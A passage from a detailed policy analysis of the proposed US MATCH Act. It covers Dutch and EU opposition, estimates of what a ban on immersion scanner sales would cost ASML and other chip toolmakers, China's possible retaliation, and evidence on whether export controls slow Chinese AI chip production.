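The Dutch government lobbied first in private and then increasingly in public. By 24 June, cabinet members were in Washington for the second time in a short period, and trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma seemed mainly irritated after meeting his counterpart, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). That month the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI. The government hoped joining would show Congress that it was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions, according to DutchNews' *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026).

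It did not have that effect. Support for the bill grew in November after revelations about the smuggling of Nvidia's AI chips to China. The bill would heavily affect the Dutch toolmaker ASML, although the smuggled chips were an American company's products.

*Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 18 November the Dutch foreign ministry was calling extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Foreign minister Tom Berendsen repeated the objection in Beijing on 25 November and said the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily. The next day Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the United States should not set export policy for Dutch companies. If the bill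 became law, the government would ask Washington not to apply the restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026).

Speaking beside President Macron in Paris on 2 December, Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and criticised it as unilateral and "extra-jurisdictional" (Reuters, *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China*, 2026). He argued that existing agreements were enough to deal with concerns about exports of advanced technology (Dagblad010, *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML*, 2026). He planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami later that month (Xinhua, *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions*, 2026).

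In a letter to Congress the same week, the Dutch parliament argued that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made a similar argument in October, saying that limits on sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster.

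On 7 December Sjoerdsma went further than his colleagues, saying "The Netherlands cannot accept this law coming into effect," according to Darroch. He then cut short a trip to the Gulf for two days of talks in Washington.

Most of these statements are about who decides, and they leave open whether the Netherlands would choose to restrict more sales. Jetten's remark about existing agreements suggests that the Dutch government sees no need to, but he did not rule it out.

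### Support from the EU

EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič backed the Dutch after a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," he said, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relayed a report by Politico. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden also supported the Dutch position. Germany has its own interest because Zeiss is based there, as is Trumpf, which makes lasers for ASML.

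Šefčovič added that European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage". This does not answer the sponsors' main complaint, which is largely about sales that European rules allow. Leakage normally means that goods reach a buyer without permission. Chinese companies reportedly bought 89 NXT:1980i scanners in 2025, when each one needed a Dutch licence. The licensing system may therefore have worked as the Dutch government intended while still allowing sales of machines that can help to make advanced chips.

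He also offered to deepen coordination with Washington "on an equal footing". The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, joined the ministers by video. Sjoerdsma said afterwards that Greer felt a shared responsibility to discuss the matter properly, according to ANP's *Sjoerdsma voelt steun vanuit Brussel voor verzet Match Act* (2026). But Sjoerdsma acknowledged that Congress decides whether the bill passes.

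### Japan's different interests

Japan would lose less than the Netherlands from a ban on immersion scanners, because ASML sells most of them and Nikon sells only about two a year. If the United States blocked ASML but could not stop Nikon, Nikon might gain Chinese customers. The Dutch government would therefore have good reason to insist that Japan act at the same time.

The cut-off of advanced factories matters more to Japan. Tokyo Electron could lose SMIC, CXMT and YMTC as customers even though legislators dropped the specific ban on its cryogenic etchers. IO+ also lists Canon among the Japanese companies the bill could affect. Canon does not make immersion scanners, so it too would be more exposed to the factory cut-off.

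Japan avoids an open ban, so a published policy of refusing Chinese buyers would break with its approach. Japanese officials could instead reject licence applications one by one, which would be less conspicuous and might satisfy the April substitute. They would need broader powers to impose the factory cut-off, because it would apply to nearly everything an advanced factory buys and their licence list covers only particular types of machine.

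### What Europe could do in return

The ministers have already discussed what to do if the act passes. Sjoerdsma would not name any measures but said a joint European response was very important. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) also reported that Brussels was considering retaliation.

EU law offers two main instruments. The first, the blocking statute of 1996, can forbid European companies to comply with foreign laws that the EU has listed. If the EU added the MATCH Act, ASML would face American penalties for selling to China and European penalties for refusing to sell because of the American ban. When the EU applied the statute to US sanctions on Iran in 2018, most large European companies left Iran anyway. The Dutch government would also have to punish ASML for protecting its supply of American parts, which it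 is unlikely to want to do.

The newer anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023, lets the EU retaliate when a foreign government uses trade pressure to force a policy change. The EU could impose tariffs or keep American companies out of public contracts. A law requiring allies to change their export rules or face US controls looks like the kind of case the instrument was meant for, but the procedure is slow. The Commission can take up to four months to examine a complaint, and a qualified majority of member states must then agree that coercion occurred.

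A qualified majority requires at least 15 of the 27 EU countries, with 65% of the EU's population. The Netherlands and the five governments that supported it on 30 November represent about 45% of the population. They would need at least nine more countries, and a government that criticises the bill may not want a trade dispute over it.

Europe's most powerful threat would be to restrict ASML's sales to the United States, because Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona plants rely on its scanners. It is also the least believable threat, because the Netherlands would be endangering much of ASML's other business to protect sales to China, which make up about a fifth of the company's revenue.

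### Does a deadline produce agreement?

The sponsors think allies will keep delaying until they face a deadline and a penalty. John Moolenaar, the House sponsor who chairs the China committee, told a Dutch newspaper that the United States and the Netherlands share a security interest, according to IO+. If so, the deadline would only speed up a ban that the Netherlands ought to want.

Earlier agreements partly support the sponsors' case. In 2019, heavy American pressure led the Dutch government to block ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute. The closest precedent for the MATCH Act is the dispute over ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i machines. The United States claimed authority over some shipments of them in 2023, and the Dutch government regained it a year later by requiring its own licence.

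But the sales continued in 2025 despite the Dutch licence requirement. American pressure had produced a rule that looked similar to the US one but allowed much more. Supporters of the act can fairly conclude that it has to test how allies decide on licence applications as well as which machines they list. Testing those decisions is also the part that intrudes most on Dutch sovereignty.

The earlier agreements took longer than the bill would allow. Japan's controls took effect 289 days after the US rules of October 2022, and the Dutch controls after 329 days. The Dutch licence requirement for the two older scanners came about 325 days after the US rule that prompted it. None of the three would have met a 240-day deadline, and only Japan's would have met a 300-day one. The Netherlands could move faster now because it already licenses most of the machines, but it would still have to agree to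 refuse the sales, which it did not do in the earlier talks.

The United States also asked for less in those talks. The 2023 Dutch rules allowed ASML to sell the NXT:1980i to most of its Chinese customers, whereas the MATCH Act would end nearly all immersion sales to Chinese-owned factories. Dutch ministers could also present the earlier controls as a national decision. That would be harder under a public American deadline, especially for a minister who has said his country cannot accept the law.

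Losing Dutch goodwill matters because the United States depends on Dutch cooperation in specific ways. Dutch officials decide on licences for EUV scanners, which matter more to advanced chips than any machine on the MATCH Act's list. Dutch customs officers inspect the shipments, and the government can obtain ASML's records of where its machines are and how they are used. Sjoerdsma told Greer that the two countries had world-class cooperation on export controls and should not put it at risk. The Netherlands has its own reasons to keep EUV machines out of China, so it would probably not retaliate by allowing their sale there. It could more easily adopt the required rules and then put little effort into enforcing them.

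Reiners expects coercion to strengthen anti-American and pro-Chinese politicians in Europe, just when the EU is becoming tougher on China for its own economic reasons. He also writes that European governments do not share Washington's interest in undermining China's AI industry. If he is right, a deadline cannot resolve the whole disagreement, which is about the purpose of the controls as well as their strictness.

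An agreement would be easier if the United States asked for less. The Netherlands could block sales of immersion scanners and restrict servicing only for factories that make advanced chips or have close ties to companies that do. In return, BIS could keep the Dutch exemption from the foreign direct product rule. This narrower ban would fit the Dutch practice of judging each case and would block the sales that matter most for AI chips. But officials would again have to find out what a Chinese factory really makes, a problem the sponsors wanted a countrywide ban to avoid.

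## Estimating what the ban would cost

ASML has the most to lose from a countrywide ban on immersion scanners, because it makes nearly all of them. Its sales to China are only a starting point for estimating the loss. They include dry scanners, which the countrywide control does not cover, and machines for existing foreign-owned factories, which Busan Ilbo reports are still exempt under the December text. ASML could also sell some of the blocked scanners to customers elsewhere.

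### What toolmakers earn in China

ASML's 2025 sales were €32.7 billion, according to China Money Network's *Dutch Minister Heads to Washington to Challenge China Chip Restrictions* (2026). The Next Web puts China's share at 33%, or about €10.8 billion. The table compares ASML's figures with those of the other large toolmakers for financial years that ended in 2025.

| Company | Financial year | China's share of sales | Sales to China |
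|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | To December 2025 | 33% | €10.8 billion |
| Applied Materials | To October 2025 | About 30% | About $8.5 billion |
| Lam Research | To June 2025 | About 34% | About $6 billion |
| KLA | To June 2025 | About 33% | About $4 billion |
| Tokyo Electron | To March 2025 | About 42% | About ¥1 trillion |

ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its 2026 sales, as Zhang (2026) reports in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. The company forecasts total sales of €44–45 billion for the year, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026). These figures imply sales to China of about €8.9 billion.

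Estimates based on a single quarter can be very inaccurate. China accounted for 42% of ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2025), but only about 14% in the second quarter of 2026. China's share of Lam's sales reached 43% in the quarter to September 2025, and the company already expected it to fall below 30% in 2026.

The American companies' losses are harder to estimate than ASML's. Their most advanced machines already need a licence for any buyer in China, and SMIC and YMTC are on the Entity List. Much of the new loss would probably come from CXMT, which can still buy American equipment for some of its production. The companies' totals for China do not show how much revenue comes from CXMT.

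In October 2025, Applied Materials forecast that a different rule, the affiliates rule, would cost it $110 million in one quarter and $600 million over the following year. BIS suspended that rule a few weeks later. The Next Web's report that Applied expected to lose $600–710 million of Chinese revenue in its 2026 financial year refers to this forecast, not to the cost of the ban.

### Where the $9 billion comes from

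The largest estimate for ASML is that up to $9 billion of Chinese sales are at risk, a figure IO+ attributes to the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad. That is close to everything ASML expects to sell in China in 2026. In April, Suri estimated up to $8 billion. ASML was then forecasting total sales of €36–40 billion, according to 虎嗅网's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026), and a fifth of that is €7.2–8 billion. The estimate probably grew because ASML was having a better year, since the bill had not become stricter.

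ASML would lose the whole amount only if it also stopped selling dry scanners, which independent makers of older chips could still buy. Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. The bill alone would not cause that, but it could happen if Beijing punished the company for obeying the American rules.

The figure at the other end, $1–1.5 billion, covers only servicing. ASML's worldwide service and upgrade business is much larger, and brought in €2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to ASML (2026), and €3.3 billion in the third. The servicing figure understates the cost of the whole act because it leaves out the scanners that ASML could no longer sell.

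JPMorgan's estimate lies between the two. The bank's analysts expect the law to cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% and its earnings per share by about 12%, according to Pascoe (2026), in *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*. In their worst case, ASML would lose up to half its revenue from servicing immersion scanners in China, and Chinese demand for less advanced equipment would fall by about a third. Pascoe also writes that ASML earns around half its revenue in China. A 10% loss of total revenue would then equal about a fifth of its Chinese revenue, but it would equal half if China's share is 20%.

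A higher estimate of 14–15% has been attributed to Bank of America. If China accounts for 20% of ASML's sales, a loss that large would require ASML to lose more than 70% of its Chinese sales without replacing any of them. That is possible if the ban covers most immersion scanners and their servicing, but the estimate would be too high if ASML replaced much of the lost business with sales to other customers.

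### From blocked scanners to lost profit

A rough calculation for 2026 shows why the estimates differ so much. It starts with the Center for Technology & Statecraft's figures, cited in the discussion of installed machines, which imply that Chinese companies bought 89 NXT:1980i scanners in 2025 at about €65 million each. Those purchases total €5.8 billion, or 54% of ASML's Chinese sales. This is compatible with IO+'s figure of more than $13 billion for Chinese purchases of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026.

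If immersion scanners make up the same share of the €8.9 billion expected for 2026, the ban would block sales worth €4.8 billion, or about 73 machines. Servicing adds roughly €1 billion. The loss then depends on how many of the 73 scanners ASML can sell elsewhere:

lost sales = €4.8 billion × (1 − share sold elsewhere) + €1 billion

lost gross profit = lost sales × gross margin

Gross margin is the share of sales left after the cost of making the products, and ASML expects about 56% for 2026. ASML's *Q2 2026 financial results* (2026) reports research spending of €1.3 billion for the quarter, or €5.2 billion a year at that rate. The last row of the table assumes that ASML's research spending would fall by the same percentage as its sales.

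| | None sold elsewhere | Half sold elsewhere | 90% sold elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra scanners that other customers buy | 0 | 37 | 66 |
| Lost sales | €5.8 billion | €3.4 billion | €1.5 billion |
| Share of ASML's total sales | 13% | 8% | 3% |
| Lost gross profit | €3.2 billion | €1.9 billion | €0.8 billion |
| Cut in research, if proportional | €0.7 billion | €0.4 billion | €0.2 billion |

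ASML would have little financial reason to make those research cuts soon. Even in the first column, it would earn about €21.7 billion in gross profit, compared with roughly €17 billion in 2025. The loss could still hurt research later if the AI boom ended and ASML had no Chinese orders to fall back on.

The middle and right-hand columns look plausible because customers outside China are waiting for machines. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that ASML expects its planned capacity to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. Customers are also paying in advance. ASML's contract liabilities, mostly customer payments for products it has yet to deliver, rose from €3.4 billion at the start of 2026 to €9.3 billion.

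But 73 scanners is a lot for other customers to absorb. ASML delivers about 130 immersion machines a year and plans to raise capacity by about 30% in 2027, to roughly 170. If Chinese companies bought 73 of those, other customers would get about 97. To replace China completely, those customers would need to want all 170 and have the space and trained staff for them. ASML has said that demand exceeds its plans, but it hasn't said by how many immersion scanners.

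JPMorgan's 10% fits this calculation if other customers buy a little over a quarter of the blocked machines. They may buy more than that in 2028 if the shortage lasts that long. But ASML might also add another 30% of capacity in 2028, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The more machines it builds, the sooner it runs out of waiting customers, and the more losing the Chinese market would hurt.

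All these estimates assume that Washington enforces the law. *ASML en de Match Act* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reports that Sebastian Reyn, ASML's head of geopolitical affairs, told Dutch members of parliament that enforcement was not certain even if Congress passed the law. An investor who saw a 50% chance of full enforcement would halve the expected loss. ASML would still have to decide how many scanners to build without knowing whether it could ship them to China.

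### How earlier warnings turned out

Toolmakers have overestimated the cost of export controls before. After the US rules of October 2022, Lam Research warned that it would lose $2–2.5 billion of sales in 2023, and Applied Materials expected to lose up to $2.5 billion in its 2023 financial year. Applied's total sales rose that year from $25.8 billion to $26.5 billion. Its Chinese sales held steady, then jumped to about $10 billion the next year. Lam's sales did fall in 2023, but chipmakers were also cutting spending on memory factories, so the fall does not measure the effect of the rules.

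In January 2024, ASML told investors that export restrictions would affect 10–15% of its sales in China. Its total sales there then grew from about €7.3 billion in 2023 to €10.2 billion in 2024.

The warnings proved wrong mainly because, when advanced Chinese factories could not buy equipment, other Chinese companies bought equipment for older chips. A countrywide ban would prevent such replacement sales of immersion scanners. The earlier forecasts are therefore better evidence about etching and deposition tools than about ASML's scanners, since independent Chinese factories could still buy most etching and deposition tools.

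The fall in ASML's Chinese sales in 2026 is a closer comparison. In October 2025 chief executive Christophe Fouquet predicted that they would "decline significantly", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025). The same day ASML (2025) said only that it did not expect total sales to be lower in 2026 than in 2025. On its latest forecasts, Chinese sales will fall by about €1.9 billion while sales to the rest of the world grow by €13.7 billion. Total sales would then reach the bottom of ASML's €44–60 billion target range for 2030 four years early.

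This shows that ASML can grow quickly while selling less to China, but demand for AI chips was booming for other reasons, so the lost Chinese orders may not have caused any of the growth elsewhere. ASML had also planned for the decline, which was spread over a year, whereas the act could block most immersion sales within months. If customers rushed to order before the deadline, ASML would lose less in the first year and more in the second.

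### What economists have measured

The most relevant study of past controls is less reassuring about whether suppliers can replace lost customers. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, used supply-chain records to find American companies whose Chinese customers had come under US export controls. It compared these suppliers with similar companies that had no such customers.

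The affected suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including ones that the controls did not target. The researchers found no evidence that the suppliers made up for this with new customers in the United States or friendly countries. Their share prices fell by about 2.5% more than market movements would explain, a combined loss of $130 billion in stock market value. The suppliers' profits and employment also declined, as did bank lending to them.

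The $130 billion is a fall in share value, which reflects profits that investors expected over many years rather than one year's sales. Some of the fall may also reflect fear of Chinese retaliation or of further controls. The study covers American suppliers of many kinds of product, most of whom lack ASML's queue of customers. Its finding about ordinary Chinese customers is more relevant here, because it shows that suppliers can lose some of their permitted business even when a control covers only named companies. The extra cost of a countrywide ban may therefore be smaller than a comparison of the written rules suggests.

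*Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, modelled a complete end to American chip sales to China. It estimated that US companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year and cut research spending by about 24%. The model ties research spending to revenue, so the large cut in research follows almost directly from that assumption.

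That link is reasonable for a company with no other source of growth. It works poorly for ASML in 2026, which could lose €5.8 billion of sales and still have more money for research than a year earlier. ITIF's scenario also blocks all trade in finished chips, which is much larger than the trade in scanners. Its $77 billion figure should not be used to estimate the MATCH Act's cost. The study is more useful as a reminder that the effects of repeated controls could add up, because a toolmaker may recover more easily from losing one product line than from losing a whole market.

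### Chips for cars and appliances

Companies that buy chips would bear some of the cost. China makes a large share of the world's ordinary chips, and immersion scanners print the finest layers of the 28-nanometre generation. The ban on servicing threatens buyers more than the ban on sales, because it could reduce the output of existing factories.

A simple formula gives a sense of the effect on prices:

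price rise (%) ≈ supply lost (%) ÷ (response of buyers + response of other producers)

The price increase depends on how much buyers cut their purchases, and how much other producers raise their output, when the price goes up by 1%. Both responses are small at first, because a carmaker cannot redesign a car quickly and a new chip factory takes years to build. If buyers cut their purchases by 0.2% and other producers raise their output by 0.3%, losing 3% of supply would raise prices by about 6%, and losing 15% would raise them by about 30%.

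If a car contained $150 worth of the affected chips, those increases would add $9 or $45 to its cost, which most buyers would hardly notice. A shortage is the greater danger, because a factory cannot finish a car without a part that costs a few dollars. In September 2021, during the last major shortage, the consultancy AlixPartners forecast that carmakers would lose production of 7.7 million vehicles and $210 billion of revenue that year. That shortage had other causes, including the pandemic and carmakers' cancelled orders. A gradual slowdown in Chinese expansion would also give buyers much more time to find other suppliers.

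Many car and appliance chips, including power chips, simple sensors and most controllers, come from older generations that dry scanners can print. The act would do less harm to the factories that make them, unless SMIC or another company subject to the factory cut-off owns those factories.

American officials also worry about the opposite problem, a glut of cheap Chinese chips that drives other producers out of business. In December 2025 the US trade representative found that China's policies on ordinary chips were unfair and announced a tariff that would start at zero and rise in June 2027. On that view, slower growth in Chinese chipmaking benefits chipmakers such as GlobalFoundries and Texas Instruments, even if their customers pay more. It would help ASML too, since those companies might buy some of the scanners that China could not. If factories outside China expand, ASML will recover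 some sales and the chip shortage will ease, but the first few years could be difficult for both ASML and chip buyers.

### How China might retaliate

On 25 April 2026, within three days of the House committee's vote, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) responded that the bills would disrupt global chip supply chains if they became law. It promised to "decisively take necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies but did not specify the measures.

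The ministry had many ways to respond by then. In December 2024, a day after BIS published its largest package of chip tool controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers use gallium in power and radio chips, and germanium goes into infrared lenses and optical fibre. In November 2025 China suspended the ban for a year but kept its licence requirement. The US Geological Survey had estimated in 2024 that a complete ban on gallium and germanium exports would cut American economic output by about $3.4 billion, roughly equal to ASML's largest gross profit loss in the calculation above.

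China's restrictions on rare earths did more damage. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals and the magnets that contain them. Some are essential to small, powerful motors. Within weeks, parts shortages had led Ford to close its Chicago assembly plant for a week and Suzuki to stop making the Swift in Japan. China eased some of the restrictions in November after talks with the United States.

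Such a dispute can quickly disrupt car production. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes billions of simple chips. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packages many of them, and Honda had to stop production at a factory in Mexico. China soon allowed exports for civilian use again, but in July 2026 its commerce ministry was still answering questions about how to end the dispute between Nexperia's European head office and its Chinese owner, Wingtech (MOFCOM, 2026).

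China has also acted against individual companies. In 2023 it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips, and Micron said that a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue was at risk. The measures in 2026 have been narrower:

- In June China restricted exports to 10 American organisations and took government procurement measures against 46 American companies, according to MOFCOM (2026). It was responding to a US list of companies linked to the Chinese military.
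- In August it tightened controls on drone parts going to the United States, opened a security investigation into imported printers and copiers, and put six American organisations on a countermeasure list. The ministry called its response "generally restrained", according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026).
- In November it threatened further countermeasures over the US rule on remote access to AI chips, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported.

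These cases suggest that China would probably respond to the act, but they do not show how strongly. China used both the printer investigation and the rare earth licences to retaliate, but the investigation was a nuisance, while the licences stopped car factories. China has reason to limit its response if it hopes to negotiate, but less reason if Congress has left the president nothing to offer.

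ASML would be an obvious target for Chinese retaliation. The Next Web reports that regulations from April 2026 allow more than 15 Chinese agencies to monitor supply chains and authorise legal action against companies that harm them. A customer in China could also sue ASML for breaking a service contract. Suri warns that the bill could expose allied countries to costly retaliation, even though it depends on their cooperation. The Netherlands, for example, could lose access to Chinese materials over a ban it had opposed.

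### Is the loss small beside the security gain?

The sponsors reply that a few billion euros is a modest price for limiting China's AI chips and weapons. FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that DUV lithography is easier to control than anything else China needs for its AI chips, according to IO+. House sponsor John Moolenaar adds that ASML would eventually lose these sales anyway, because Chinese toolmakers will push it out of the market.

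The figures on toolmakers' profits support the sponsors. In the calculation, ASML loses at most €3.2 billion of gross profit a year, while the United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence. This comparison is easier for American officials to make than for Dutch ones, because ASML, a Dutch company, would bear most of the loss and the United States would claim much of the benefit.

Moolenaar's point also reduces the estimate, though by less than he implies. If ASML could go on selling €4.8 billion of immersion scanners a year, a five-year ban would block €24 billion in sales. If Chinese machines would instead have taken another fifth of those sales each year after the first, the ban would block €14.4 billion. But the same assumption weakens the case for the ban, since Chinese factories that can replace ASML's scanners so quickly would not be held back for long. Supporters need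 to assume the same rate of Chinese progress when they estimate the ban's cost and its benefit.

Retaliation could easily outweigh the toolmakers' losses. To use invented numbers, a 10% chance that China responded with a cut-off costing the United States and its allies $50 billion would mean an expected cost of $5 billion. A $50 billion loss is not extreme beside the $210 billion of revenue that AlixPartners expected carmakers to lose in 2021. The sponsors' claim would be much stronger with an estimate of this risk and a plan for reducing it, such as stockpiling magnets and gallium.

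The sponsors also need to compare their ban with a narrower one. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that two in every ten scanners would go to advanced production. Refusing only those sales would cost ASML about €1 billion a year before it found other buyers. Refusing the rest would cost another €3.8 billion, and would improve security only by stopping front companies, buyers who later switch to advanced production, and the supply of ordinary chips for weapons. Whether the wider ban is worth the extra money depends mostly on how many buyers are fronts.

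## Judging whether the ban slows China

The ban would succeed if it left China with fewer advanced chips than it would otherwise have had, in years when the shortage mattered, without greatly speeding up China's work on its own scanners. Nobody can observe what China would have done without a ban, so a rise or fall in output is weak evidence on its own. If Chinese output doubled under the ban but would otherwise have tripled, the ban would be working. Output could also fall because demand for AI chips collapsed, in which case the ban might have had no effect.

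### What to measure

| Measure | Newest estimate | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers | SMIC: 60,000 a month in 2026 | Includes wafers on which most chips fail |
| Yield (the share of chips that work) | Unpublished, but below TSMC's | Depends on the size of the chip |
| AI processors | Huawei: 1.5 million in 2026 | Many contain foreign parts |
| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT: 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 | Early production wastes many wafers |
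| Chinese-made tools | 35% of Chinese fabs' purchases in 2025 | Bans, subsidies and better tools could all raise it |

The wafer figure comes from SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated the number of processors and cites SemiAnalysis for the memory figure. Tom's Hardware attributes the figure for the share of Chinese-made tools to China's semiconductor industry association.

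The best single measure would be the number of AI processors China makes each year with both its own logic chips and its own memory, because Huawei could keep making those after its stocks of foreign parts ran out.

### How much China makes in 2026

SMIC does not publish how many advanced chips it makes. SemiAnalysis put the company's capacity for 7-nanometre and more advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, when quarterly revenue first reached $3 billion. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter. Both totals include revenue from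 older chips, and SMIC has also raised its prices, so the growth does not show that it is making more advanced chips.

Yield matters as much as the number of wafers. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so a large chip is more likely to have one:

yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × chip area)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip and an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips would work. By the same formula, 18% of the roughly 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's 2025 processor, the Ascend 910C, would work, compared with 35% of the roughly 400-square-millimetre dies in its 2026 successor, the Ascend 950. Both processors use two dies. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve yield, since TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies and SMIC will have to make most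 of the 950's.

Teardowns, in which engineers open a finished chip and measure it, are the most direct evidence of what SMIC can do. SMIC made Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor on its newest 7-nanometre-class process. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a teardown of the chip found its transistors packed more densely than before, but that it was still much less efficient than foreign rivals. A teardown cannot show how many faulty chips SMIC threw away to make that one.

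For Huawei's AI processors, Epoch AI worked backwards from the memory available to each model:

| Processor | Source of memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | High-bandwidth memory from Samsung, stockpiled before the US controls or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | High-bandwidth memory from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
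| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Only 16% of the 1.5 million processors would contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The smuggling figures are the least certain. Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in revenue at two Samsung distributors that allegedly sold restricted memory to China, and calls the result highly speculative.

Other estimates rely on people in the supply chain. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, which matches Epoch AI's figure. The American Enterprise Institute's figure of 1.6 million counts dies, so it would mean only 800,000 two-die processors. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, an unconfirmed Bloomberg report carried by Gulf News, describes a plan to double production of Huawei's main AI chip. Targets that a company's contacts give to journalists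 may also prove too optimistic.

Chinese and foreign analysts disagree about what limits production. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) identifies SMIC's capacity as the limit. Cambricon, one of SMIC's customers, wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*). Epoch AI thinks high-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit, at least for Huawei. Both could be right, because Huawei can avoid the memory shortage by making more 950PRs, but that uses more of SMIC's wafers.

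Huawei is far behind Nvidia however it divides its production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 processors will have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, Nvidia chips from 2022, while Nvidia's output will equal 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or up to 6% at the extremes of the estimate.

### What earlier controls did

The ban on EUV has the clearest effect. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its latest processors. SMIC also takes longer to make chips. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from the first step to the finished package, compared with three for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Multi-patterning explains part of the delay because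 it adds steps, but TSMC's greater experience must explain some of it too.

The controls' effect on quantity is harder to see because Huawei relied on foreign parts. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped about 507,000 AI processors in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. But Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC. At two dies per processor, that is enough for 1.45 million processors, more than the estimated total for both years. Epoch AI reports that Huawei got around US controls by buying TSMC wafers through another company, and that Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the US restricted it.

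The rise in shipments therefore shows that controls on finished dies and memory came too late or were too easy to evade. It is weak evidence on whether controls on chipmaking tools had failed. Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out in 2026, so output in 2027 will be a much better test of what Chinese factories can produce on their own.

Subsidies and skill also make the ban's effect harder to judge. The third phase of China's national chip investment fund has about $48 billion. The AI Futures Project attributes much of SMIC's rise to its chief executive, Liang Mong Song, and the engineers he brought with him after working at TSMC and Samsung. Export controls on machines could not remove what those engineers already knew. The controls may even have increased the subsidies, since Beijing had more reason to pay for Chinese equipment once it could no longer count on foreign suppliers.

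No study has cleanly separated these causes. Comparing China before and after October 2022 mixes the effects of the controls with those of the AI boom, the subsidies and the stockpiles. Comparing listed companies with unlisted ones doesn't work well either, because BIS chose the listed companies for their progress and they can get help from unlisted partners. There is also no other country with a similar chip industry and no controls to compare China with. A researcher could compare machines that the US restricted with ones it didn't, but officials restricted the machines that are hardest to copy, so Chinese progress on those might have been slow anyway.

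Saif Khan, a former official at the US National Security Council and Commerce Department, says that controls on tools have already greatly reduced the quality and quantity of China's AI chips. The evidence for lower quality is strong. Lower quantity is plausible, but the size of the reduction is mostly a matter of judgement.

### Why both sides cite China's tool imports

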